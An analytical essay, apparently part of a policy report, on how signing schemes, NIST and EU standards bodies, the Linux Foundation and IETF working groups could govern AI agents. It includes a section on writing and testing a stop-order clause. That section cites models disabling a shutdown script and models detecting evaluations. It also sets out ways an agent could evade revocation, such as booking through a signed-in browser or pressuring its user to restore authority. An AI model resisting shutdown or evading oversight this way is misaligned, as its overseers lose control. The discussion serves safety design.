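A small hotel can't reliably tell which visitors to its website are software, but it may already pay a network such as Cloudflare or Akamai to filter out unwanted traffic. These networks sit between many websites and their visitors. If they turned away agents that don't sign their requests, developers would have to start signing, regardless of the IETF's progress on the standard. Governments could have a similar effect by writing a standard into law or purchasing contracts, and AI developers could do it by building a rule into the protocols that agents already use.

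### Networks that check signatures

For now, these networks mostly reward agents that sign their requests, without penalizing those that don't. AWS (2025) announced in November that its web firewall would automatically allow AI agents that prove their identity with Web Bot Auth, relying on two IETF drafts. The IETF listed the signing draft as a working group document only about nine months later. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents", whose first members included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Goose, from the payments company Block. Akamai also checks signatures, then lets each customer allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

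A signature therefore doesn't guarantee entry. Cloudflare gives its own signed browsing service a bot score of 1, meaning the visitor is almost certainly software, so a site that blocks all software could still block it.

There is no confirmed case of AWS, Cloudflare or Akamai refusing an agent merely because it hadn't signed. Edge Network, a smaller company, comes closer to refusing unsigned agents. Its sample code for customers sends signed agents to the site's API, admits visitors who seem human, and blocks the rest as "automation that refused to identify itself". A hotel that copied this code would enforce a signing rule today, although an agent that imitated a person well enough would still get in.

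Refusing unsigned software would be expensive at the moment. Edge Network describes adoption of Web Bot Auth as early and uneven, and notes that Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from Googlebot, which indexes pages for search. A hotel that refused unsigned software would have to exempt Googlebot or risk disappearing from Google's results. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, also warns against blocking agents that bring in sales. It cites an Adobe finding that AI-referred visitors to US shopping sites bought something about 31% more often than average. Many of those visitors were presumably people who had clicked a link in a chatbot's answer, so the figure is weak evidence about agents. Still, a hotel with empty rooms has an obvious reason to accept bookings made by a customer's agent.

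It is also unclear whether these companies should have so much influence. Cloudflare employs one of the signing draft's two authors, chooses its partners for the signed-agent category, and sells websites protection from other bots. *Verify an AI Agent* (2026), a practitioner's guide, credits Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI with making Web Bot Auth the de facto standard by deploying it together before any RFC existed. If a signing rule takes effect because a few networks enforce it, those networks become the kind of choke point that the IETF group's early draft charter was meant to avoid.

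### The US government: guidance, so far

Congress required phone companies to sign calls, but no comparable US law requires agents to sign anything. The government's main effort is at NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.

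NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a more specific project on agent identity. It published a concept paper that month, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, described a planned project to demonstrate how companies could identify agents and control their access. However, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still asks for views on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the best approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the federal government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, explains.)

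NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, largely agrees with AIMS that companies should build on what they have. It recommends OAuth and SPIFFE as starting points and describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that adds to them. It mainly objects that people are repeating old mistakes, such as giving an agent their own password or a key that never expires. It also warns that an agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading.

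Fisher and Galluzzo are less confident about consumers. A business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, or over whether the customer hands it a password. They conclude that the secure method will also have to be the easy one. The NCCoE project won't help much with this at first because, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later phases might. Starting inside companies is sensible, since a company can control its own agents, but it leaves out Maria's case because travel.example's agent is an outsider to bookings.example.

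NIST's guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that it often influences what regulators expect and buyers ask for. A federal agency could require its suppliers' agents to follow a particular specification, which would give those suppliers a reason to build it into the products they sell to other customers. There is no confirmed case of an agency doing this for AI agents.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 it released an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The following month, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training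 and testing of highly capable agents (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*).

A more forceful option under discussion is a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set it up, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Six leading AI developers are part of the accord behind this plan. If they had to obey the organisation's rules, the organisation could make an IETF specification binding on them without a new law. It could also ignore the IETF and write its own rules.

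### Europe's standards come from other bodies

The European Union has a formal way to give a voluntary standard legal weight. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, to write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can meet those requirements another way, but then it has to show that its method does so.

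The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, received its reference in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a company organises and checks its work on high-risk AI systems (quality management) and is not a protocol for agents.

Companies also have longer to prepare. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has moved the main deadline for high-risk systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and that some others have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

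The IETF and W3C can't write harmonised standards because EU law reserves that job for the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Their best option is to have a European standard cite their work. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so a European standard on logging could cite the record format that Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to develop. The IETF would have to write that format first, and it has not yet confirmed a group to do so.

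Public purchasing is another route. Under a 2012 regulation, the Commission can identify specifications from bodies such as the IETF for governments to cite when they buy technology, as it did in 2014 for the internet addressing standard IPv6. This route might suit agent identity better than the AI Act does, because an AI agent that books travel probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement.

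One of the Act's transparency rules, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers many more agents. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. If Maria's agent phoned the hotel, the receptionist should be told that the caller was software. The rule seems to have little bearing on requests from one program to another, which most of the IETF's proposals concern.

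### The Linux Foundation and the agent protocols

AI developers have their own venue, so they don't have to wait for any of this. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed Goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. The new foundation had nearly 150 member organisations in early 2026 and later added 43 more in a single quarter, including Stripe, GoDaddy and some government organisations.

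Google gave its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it is a separate project there, outside the new foundation, according to the website MCPowered. The project's members include AWS and Microsoft, InfoQ (2025) reported. A company that wanted both protocols to include the same safety rule would therefore have to persuade two communities.

Money plays a more open role at the Agentic AI Foundation than at the IETF. Organisations join the foundation at different tiers, and each of the eight members in the top tier, Platinum, has one representative on its Technical Committee. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, but it doesn't write MCP. MCPowered reports that the protocol's maintainers still run its day-to-day development, while the Linux Foundation handles legal matters and governance. Large companies therefore have most of the say over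 which projects are admitted, but rather less over the text of the specification.

The maintainers also move much faster than an IETF working group. They released one version of MCP in November 2025 and the next eight months later, in July 2026, while an average RFC in the 2018 sample took more than three years. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) calls the July version "a break with the standard we’ve known until now". That version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, and created a formal system for adding features as optional extensions.

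Speed helps when a protocol has a security flaw. But developers have to rewrite software after each breaking change, and anyone who checked the old version for safety has to check the new one. Extensions keep the core of MCP small, which makes it easier to implement correctly, but developers could easily leave out a rule about approvals or audit records if it were added as an extension.

The IETF has no authority over MCP or A2A. At the July session on agentproto, the chairs said that a new group could refer to these protocols and coordinate with them, but could not direct them. Weiqiang Cheng wanted the IETF to form groups on agent communication to keep pace with outside communities. Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework, and the minutes record no answer.

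### Who takes part

The minutes name eight people who presented the case for agentproto, along with their employers:

| Employer | Presenters | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 3 | Telecoms equipment |
| Cisco | 2 | Network equipment |
| Nokia | 1 | Telecoms equipment |
| China Mobile | 1 | Mobile phone service |
| Alibaba | 1 | Online shopping, cloud computing and AI models |

Five of the eight worked for Huawei or Cisco. Network companies have good reasons to care about agents, which will use their equipment, but they could also sell a new layer in the network. Only Alibaba is among the best-known developers of AI models, and one of its employees told the session that Alibaba was already deploying MCP. The minutes don't give employers for most other speakers, so they can't show whose views the remaining 360 or so people on the attendance list represented.

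The leading American AI developers take part, but mostly in work other than agentproto. OpenAI and Google employees have co-written drafts on identity, but nobody from either company presented agentproto. If the companies that build the most capable agents focus on identity and the Linux Foundation, a session protocol from network companies may never have many users.

Nationality complicates this further. Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba are Chinese, while NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Rachmany told the session that the IETF had to deal with a large geopolitical shift, including the growing influence of Chinese and Southeast Asian developers. An open forum where American and Chinese engineers argue over the same text is valuable in that situation, but it would be less so if either government started to treat a specification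 as belonging to the other side.

AI safety researchers appear to have little presence in these discussions. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that its AI identity group includes people from technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, as well as independent researchers who work daily with identity systems. Such people are well placed to notice that someone could steal a token, but they may know much less about why a model misreads or ignores an instruction. The Box Commons, a group with safety concerns, did ask NIST in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to require certification of an agent's behaviour before the agent could act in sensitive settings, but this was one of more than 600 responses.

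People like Maria are even harder to find. During the July session, Thomas Hardjono asked in the chat whether the framework would let people designate who is legally liable for an agent, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. Lawyers would raise questions that engineers might miss, but they don't represent the people whose money an agent spends or whose messages it reads.

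### What it costs to be heard

Following a mailing list is free, and RFC 9501, an IETF rule from 2023, requires a free way to attend meetings online. The barrier to taking part is therefore low for someone who can read a draft and write a clear email.

Gaining influence takes more time and money. Anyone who wanted to attend all three IETF meetings in person in 2026 had to travel to Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco, pay for registration and hotels, and give up three working weeks. They also had to keep up with the reading between meetings. Huawei can pay several people to do this as their job, while a disability charity with one technologist would have to drop other work. The charity would also have to choose which venue to follow, because a rule it cares about might appear in Web Bot Auth, WIMSE, MCP or an NCCoE guide.

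### Is the process legitimate?

The best argument for the IETF is that outsiders can see what it does. The public can read the minutes of the agentproto session, including the vote against the proposed scope. During the session, the chairs confirmed that people could submit changes to the charter immediately. Participants can also appeal decisions up to the Internet Architecture Board, with or without a large employer's backing.

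The bodies whose standards can change a company's legal position in Europe are harder to follow than the IETF, which can't make anyone comply but lets the public watch its engineers argue. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the EU's watchdog wanted more openness about how these bodies write standards for the AI Act.

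But people can watch the process without being represented in it, and many choices about agents only look technical. At the July session, Altanai Bisht wanted agentproto to carry signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media. Whether people should have that protection is a public question, but the session could consider it only as a question of the charter's scope. Similarly, a hotel's ability to track Maria may depend on how long an identifier lasts, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor detail.

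The IETF's decision rule makes this worse for people who aren't engineers. A disability group might object that a signing rule would shut out people who run their own agents. That is a strong case, but it will get much further if the group can show that these agents share no key with other users, so every site can recognise them individually. A group without an engineer might never find that argument.

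The Internet Society offers some help by commenting on new IETF groups with public policy in mind. Internet Society's *New Working Groups*, written in late 2025, predicts that a group for configuring domain names will have no impact on public policy. The next entry covers SEAT, a group that deals with evidence about the software a machine is running, and gives only its name and the date of its charter. SEAT deserves a fuller entry, because companies could use such evidence to decide whose software to accept. A few paragraphs in plain language on each agent group would take little work and would let consumer groups decide where to spend their time.

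The IETF's process seems good enough for deciding how an agent should sign a request, but it is a poor basis for deciding which agents a hotel may refuse or who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A government that wants to make an agent standard compulsory should first hold its own consultation on those questions, even if the IETF has already reached consensus on the text.

### Does the choice of venue weaken safety?

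A developer that disliked a safety rule in an IETF draft could take its protocol to a more permissive body or keep control of it. The proposed self-regulatory organisation would add another option. This concern is reasonable, but there is no clear case so far of a company moving an agent protocol to escape a safety requirement. MCP's history is mild evidence against the concern, because its maintainers chose to adopt OAuth's rules and then tightened their checks, although nobody could require them to.

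The gaps between venues look like a bigger problem now. DAWN leaves identity to other groups, agentproto's draft charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour, and the NCCoE has set aside untrusted outside agents. Each decision makes sense on its own, because a group with a narrow scope is more likely to finish its work, but together they can leave a requirement outside every group's scope.

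Naveed Ihsanullah gave a good example in July, the need for a lasting owner who can answer for an agent after its credentials expire. The agentproto charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, which deal with credentials for running software. Ihsanullah asked whether agentproto would list lasting ownership in its gap analysis or assume that another group had it covered, and if so, which one.

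## Can a technical standard require an agent to behave safely?

A standard could fill the gap that Ihsanullah found. A working group could require every agent to name a lasting owner who is accountable for it, and a hotel could turn away agents that don't. A rule that an agent must act in Maria's interests would be just as easy to write, but the hotel could not tell whether her agent was following it.

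A good test for any proposed requirement is whether another party can observe that the agent met it. The IETF has no official rule requiring this, and its standards contain many requirements that fail the test. TLS, for example, depends on random numbers that nobody can guess, but a website can't see how its visitor's software chose them. In 2006, a mistaken change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, left it able to generate only about 32,000 different keys of each common type. The keys looked normal and connections worked, so nobody noticed until a Debian developer discovered the fault in 2008.

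A rule that nobody can check may still be worth writing because it gives honest developers guidance. But voluntary standards have worked best when someone could refuse those who didn't conform, and a hotel can't refuse an agent for violations it can't detect.

### What another party can check

Here is how the test sorts some requirements that a working group might want to put on Maria's agent:

| Requirement | What someone else could check | What the check would miss |
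|---|---|---|
| Identify itself as an agent | The hotel can verify a signature on the request | Agents that leave it out and pass for people |
| Stay within its token's permissions | The booking site can compare each request with the token | Anything the agent does without the token |
| Get approval to spend more than $800 | The site can look for an authorization issued after Maria approved | Whether Maria read what she was approving |
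| Run only an approved model | A verifier can examine signed evidence about the software | How that model behaves in an unusual situation |
| Stop when Maria withdraws its authority | An auditor can compare records from all the services involved | Services that kept no records |
| Be honest with Maria | An auditor can find some false statements | Whether the agent misled her or made a mistake |
| Use good judgement in her interests | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

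The first three suit a protocol best because a service can check them as each message arrives. The rule on permissions is the strongest of the three because the booking site can refuse a forbidden request without trusting the agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, points out that the service's own checks protect it whether the agent is well behaved and would stay within its permission anyway, or has been hijacked and would not.

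The rule about agents identifying themselves is weaker. A hotel can confirm that an agent followed it but often can't tell when one has broken it, because an unsigned request might come from a person.

Human approvals can be partly verified. The Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* describes the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, which works alongside MCP and records approvals, overrides and handoffs in a form that other people can verify. If a reviewer corrects an agent's reply to a customer, for instance, the correction becomes part of the record. A service could require such a record before acting, but the record couldn't show how carefully the reviewer had read the reply.

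The next two requirements need attestation or an audit. Evidence about the model is harder to get than it looks in the table, because travel.example's computer can attest only to the software it runs. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company would have to supply evidence too. The hotel would then know which model made the booking, but that helps only if someone has tested the model and published the results.

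Honesty is hard to standardize because it depends on more than whether a statement is true. Suppose scout.example's subagent reports a price of $330 for a room that costs $430. The records can prove that the price was wrong, but they can't show whether the model misread the page, repeated a false price that someone had planted there, or deliberately gave a wrong answer.

Suppose the agent shows poor judgement and books a cheap hotel an hour from the city centre. Its messages look just like those from an agent that chose well. A laboratory could run thousands of practice trips to measure how often a particular model makes this mistake. That would help travel.example choose a model, but the hotel still couldn't tell whether a given booking was a mistake.

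### Asking agents to declare their intentions

Requiring each agent to state its intentions wouldn't get around this problem, because a malicious agent could lie. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (RFC 3514), a well-known IETF joke that Steven Bellovin published on 1 April 2003, illustrates the flaw. It gives every packet of internet data an "evil bit", which attackers must set to 1 and everyone else leaves at 0. Firewalls should assume that packets marked 0 are harmless. The security section warns that firewalls won't work properly if attackers fail to set the bit.

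The specification is precise, and a programmer could implement it in an afternoon. A firewall can read the bit but not the intention it is supposed to represent. An agent's signed statement that "I will act safely" would have the same problem, since the signature would prove only who made the promise.

At the agentproto session in July, according to the IETF minutes, Nicholas Jones outlined a sequence of steps for building trust between agents that included a "declaration of intent". This could be more useful than the evil bit if agents had to declare specific tasks. If Maria's agent declares that it is booking one room for at most $430, the site can compare the declaration with the purchase. McGuinness and Hardt's missions work in roughly this way. The declaration commits the agent to something the site can check, so it would help even if the agent were dishonest.

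### Writing a stop order into a specification

"An agent MUST stop when its principal revokes authority" sounds like one of the easier safety rules to standardise. But a programmer couldn't implement that sentence. It doesn't say what counts as stopping, how soon the agent has to do it, or whether the rule covers subagents. It also doesn't say how the agent can tell that the order is genuine. A usable clause might read:

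> An agent that receives a valid revocation notice for a task MUST NOT send any new request under that task's authority more than five seconds after the notice arrives. It MUST forward the notice to every subagent to which it has passed any of that authority. It MUST reply with a signed list of the requests it has sent that are still in progress.

A notice would be "valid" only if the authorization server that granted the authority had signed it, so a stranger couldn't halt Maria's trip. The five seconds allow for ordinary delays between programs, and she can see from the list what may still go through.

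Even this version forces an awkward choice. Suppose Maria cancels after the agent has bought a flight but before it has booked a hotel. The clause forbids the agent to cancel the flight, because that would be a new request. An exception for cleaning up would fix this, but it would also let the agent keep acting, and someone would have to decide which actions count as cleaning up. It is probably safer to make the agent stop and show Maria the list, even if that leaves her a few minutes less to get a refund.

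To test conformance, a laboratory could give the agent a practice trip to arrange and simulate the authorization server, booking site, hotel chain and subagent. It would then send the revocation notice at different moments: before the first search, while the subagent is searching, between the flight and the hotel, and in the middle of a payment. After each notice, the laboratory would wait five seconds and count any new requests. It would also check that the subagent had received the notice.

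The laboratory's services would have to keep accepting the agent's tokens after the revocation, because otherwise the test would show only that the services worked. The laboratory should also send a few forged revocation notices and some for a different task, and the agent should carry on after both. Otherwise an agent could pass by stopping at any message containing the word "revoked", and anyone could sabotage it by sending one.

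An agent that leaves the decision to its model may not do the same thing every time, so the laboratory needs to repeat the test. An agent that ignores one stop order in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the laboratory would need around 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

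A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the program that holds the agent's keys, rather than the model, act on the notice. That program can refuse to sign anything else for the task, whatever the model outputs. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script meant to shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those models are old now, but the design lesson still holds, because they could do this only with access to the script. A standard could require the stop mechanism to be out of the model's reach. The laboratory couldn't confirm that from messages, so it would have to inspect the code and then rely on attestation to show that travel.example was running the same code.

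### What a passing agent could still do

An agent could pass every test run and still book the hotel after Maria had told it to stop. If it can use a browser where she is signed in, it could make the booking there without using its token. The clause covers only requests made under the task's authority, and the laboratory's services wouldn't detect a booking made through the browser.

The agent might also have asked a hotel, an hour before the revocation, to book a room automatically if the price fell below $200. The price falls overnight and the hotel charges her card. The agent has still conformed, because it sent no new request.

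The agent could also persuade Maria to restore its authority. The clause doesn't stop it from warning her that she will lose the flight unless she does so within ten minutes. That warning might be helpful advice or a false claim that gets the task finished, and the result of a conformance test would be the same either way.

An agent that never receives the notice doesn't break the rule either. A working group could fix this by requiring the agent to stop unless a server has confirmed within the past minute that the task is still active. Cutting the agent's connection would then stop it. But an outage would also stop every agent it disconnected, and one halfway through moving a company's files to a new server might do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

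The agent could also behave differently outside the laboratory. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. An AI agent might do something similar without its developer intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from real use. A practice trip with invented hotels could be easy to recognise as a test.

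The standard could reduce some of these problems by also setting a rule for services. For example, a booking site MUST start refusing requests under an authority within five seconds of learning that the principal has revoked it. This rule works even when the agent ignores the order or never receives it, and a laboratory can test it with ordinary software and get the same result each time. If a working group had time to agree on only one rule, it should choose the one for services, although neither rule would cover the agent in the signed-in browser.

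### How the charters draw the line

Most groups that work on agents have decided not to standardize how agents reason. DMSC's draft charter rules out specifying how agents make decisions, learn or reason. The Agents Interest Group at the Model Context Protocol leaves planning, memory and the choice of model to developers, and focuses on "behavior at MCP interoperability boundaries", meaning what one system can observe another doing.

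This is sensible, and close to what the observability test implies. DMSC's list of threats includes spoofing and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an outsider impersonates an agent or tampers with its messages. But it omits the threat of a genuine agent using valid credentials to do something harmful, which is one of the main things people worry about.

*Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* (Wang, 2026) proposed standards for gateways that could help. They would forward requests between agents, apply policies and let operators see what was happening. If all of Maria's agents had to go through one gateway, it could add up their spending, which no single shop can do, and refuse further requests after she cancelled. But whoever ran the gateway would get a detailed picture of her life, and the gateway couldn't control an agent that had another route to the internet. The IETF session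 on the proposal was meant to discuss whether such gateways were needed at all.

The agentproto draft charter, reproduced in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), excludes standardising how agents behave, decide or plan. A separate clause excludes "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating, or producing false information, but allows work on limiting the damage through user confirmation. For example, the group wouldn't try to stop an agent from inventing a hotel, but it could work on giving the user a chance to notice before the agent pays.

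Elsewhere the charter calls for quite a lot of control over what agents do, including permissions that depend on the circumstances and a way to request confirmation before an agent acts. In the request for the session, Krishnan described "behavior-driven scopes", which would tie an agent's token to the specific operations it may perform. So behaviour was never entirely out of scope. The charter was meant to limit an agent's actions from outside without telling developers how to build the part that chooses them.

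Altanai Bisht objected to this exclusion and wanted a protocol to carry audit signals, but didn't expect it to solve the problem of deepfakes. Such signals pass the observability test because they are part of a message and the receiving application can read them. Their value would depend on who signed them and whether the signer had a reason to lie, as with the grades on phone calls.

Bisht seems right about the wording. The charter could exclude how a model reaches its decisions while keeping evidence of misuse in scope. As written, it lets a chair cite the words "behavioral security" to reject a proposal like Bisht's, even if the charter's drafters meant only to avoid a long argument about hallucinations. The heavy vote against the charter's scope gives the group a reason to rewrite the clause, though the vote doesn't show how many people objected to that clause in particular.

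An exclusion may also be temporary. According to the IETF minutes, one participant in DAWN's session that week said, "Out of scope is like future work". That is a fair description of how working groups operate, though someone has to return to an excluded subject for it to become future work.

### The IETF has taken positions on values before

The IETF's history is evidence against the view that a technical organisation should make these exclusions and that engineers shouldn't write values into protocols.

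In 1999, participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) argued over whether to add wiretapping features to protocols, since some countries required phone companies to provide them. *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), published in 2000, stated that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. The IETF reasoned that laws differ too much between countries and that an extra way to listen in makes a protocol more complex, which tends to make it less secure. Companies still built wiretapping features. RFC 2804 encouraged people to describe such designs openly so that others could examine them, and Cisco published its design as an Informational RFC in 2004.

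The IETF went further after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), or RFC 7258, says that protocol designers should treat mass surveillance as a technical attack, whatever the motive behind it, and make it harder where they can. The document is a Best Current Practice, so it represents IETF consensus, and working groups must be able to explain how they considered the problem. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote it, also asked for a proof of concept at the agentproto session.

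*The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020; RFC 8890) is the broadest of the three. It argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. By end users it means people, so Maria would count but her agent wouldn't. The Internet Architecture Board published it, so it is influential advice but doesn't carry the IETF's formal consensus. The RFC also praises web browsers for acting as intermediaries between people and websites and limiting what a site can do to a visitor's computer. An agent could protect Maria in a similar way if it really worked on her behalf.

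These three documents show that safety isn't too political for the IETF. But all three address protocol designers, and anyone can check whether the designers followed them by reading the protocol's specification. The surveillance policy led engineers to encrypt more traffic so that spies would collect less of it, but it didn't order the spies to stop.

For agents, the precedent supports requiring every protocol for delegating authority to include a way to withdraw it. It also supports requiring that an agent be able to ask for a hotel room without revealing its user's full budget, because revealing it would give the hotel an advantage over the user. It gives much less support to requiring agents to be honest, because no change to a protocol's text would make them honest.

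### Could protocols have safety considerations?

The IETF already has a way to make authors think about harm. Since 1993, every RFC has had to include a section on security. Many early authors just wrote that their memo didn't discuss security issues. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires authors to describe the attacks that apply to their protocol, say which ones it doesn't protect against and why, and explain the risks that remain for users.

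A similar section on safety could be useful in specifications for agents. It might ask:

- Which actions can an agent take through this protocol that nobody can undo?
- How can the principal stop the agent, and how long could that take?
- What could the agent do if its model followed an attacker's instructions?
- Which of the agent's statements can the other party verify, and which must it accept on trust?

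An honest answer can matter even if the protocol doesn't change. For example, Web Bot Auth lets an agent leave the body of a request unsigned, and Meunier and Major explain why in their draft. A hotel's engineer who read this would know to require a signature on the body before accepting a booking.

The guidelines would need one major change for agents. They generally assume that an attacker controls the network but hasn't taken over the computers at either end, because protecting people from a compromised computer is extremely difficult. With an AI agent, the program at one end may be the problem. Even over a secure connection to the hotel, it could book the wrong room because it had read a malicious web page or misunderstood Maria.

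A required section can also become a formality. Security sections improved partly because security experts review drafts and can send them back. Few people with comparable expertise in AI safety attend the IETF, so an author could write a few reassuring paragraphs and hear no objection. There is also some resistance to adding a section for every worthy cause. The surveillance policy explicitly does not require a separate section on monitoring, and the human rights guidelines that an affiliated research group published in 2017 remain optional.

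Still, this seems like one of the easiest improvements to make. A working group could try the four questions on its own drafts without changing any IETF rule, and drop them if the answers were useless.

### The case for agent infrastructure

The main academic argument for putting safety measures outside the model comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. Chan and colleagues compare it to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which online shops needed before people would enter their card numbers.

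Chan and colleagues point out that training a model to behave well doesn't reassure the people it deals with. Even if Maria's agent follows her instructions perfectly, she might tell it to do something illegal, and the hotel would want to know that some person will answer for it. The hotel also has no practical way to examine the model. Chan and colleagues therefore want infrastructure that connects actions to the people and agents responsible, shapes how agents deal with others, and detects and repairs harm.

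Some of their proposals resemble the IETF's work on identity and delegation, but others go well beyond it. Separate channels for agent traffic would let operators shut agents off in an emergency without cutting off everyone else. Rollbacks would let a service undo an agent's actions, which could have saved Maria from the non-refundable room. Incident reporting would give people a standard place to send evidence of harm. Much of the list passes the observability test, since none of these measures requires anyone to look inside the model.

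*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) covers a smaller area in more detail. It proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one recording what the user has authorised the agent to do. South and colleagues also want software to turn plain-language instructions into permissions that a service can enforce and an auditor can read. They argue that a rule in a model's instructions may fail when the model misreads it, while a service will apply a permission the same way every time.

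The weak point in South and colleagues' plan, as in AIMS, is the translation into permissions. If a model makes a mistake there, the service will reliably enforce the wrong permissions. Showing Maria the permissions before they take effect would help, if there are few enough for her to read.

Critics question how much these standards can achieve. Flanagan supports work on agent identity but writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. The token scheme would also miss agents that work inside a customer's own browser. To handle such agents, Loosemore suggests that businesses protect important actions with spending caps, fresh confirmations and a way to undo them, whoever seems to be taking them. These safeguards are probably worth building first, because they don't require an agreed standard.

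A more basic objection follows from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. Good infrastructure could increase these risks by giving companies the confidence to delegate decisions they would otherwise keep. HTTPS is a mixed precedent because it protected people's card numbers but also helped fraudulent shops look respectable.

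People already delegate tasks to agents, often by giving an agent their password, and a token with a limit and an expiry date is an obvious improvement on that. The objection that people might mistake a secure protocol for a reason to delegate is stronger for tasks that nobody has handed over yet, such as approving medical treatment.

### When every agent follows the protocol

Agents can also follow every rule about messages and still work together badly, because each may assume that another has done the checking.

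Suppose the travel agent sees that a room is suspiciously cheap but assumes that scout.example's subagent checked the hotel. The subagent assumes that the travel agent will check it before paying. Maria arrives to find that the hotel closed in the spring, even though both agents had valid credentials and stayed within their permissions, and the audit trail is complete.

A protocol could include a field that names the agent responsible for checking a booking. The hotel or an auditor could see whether the field was empty, but not whether the named agent had checked anything.

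A working group could go further and write that each agent MUST review the other's plan before any payment. A laboratory could confirm that the agents exchanged reviews, but a careless review has the same format as a careful one, so the agents could pass the test every time and still send Maria to the closed hotel.
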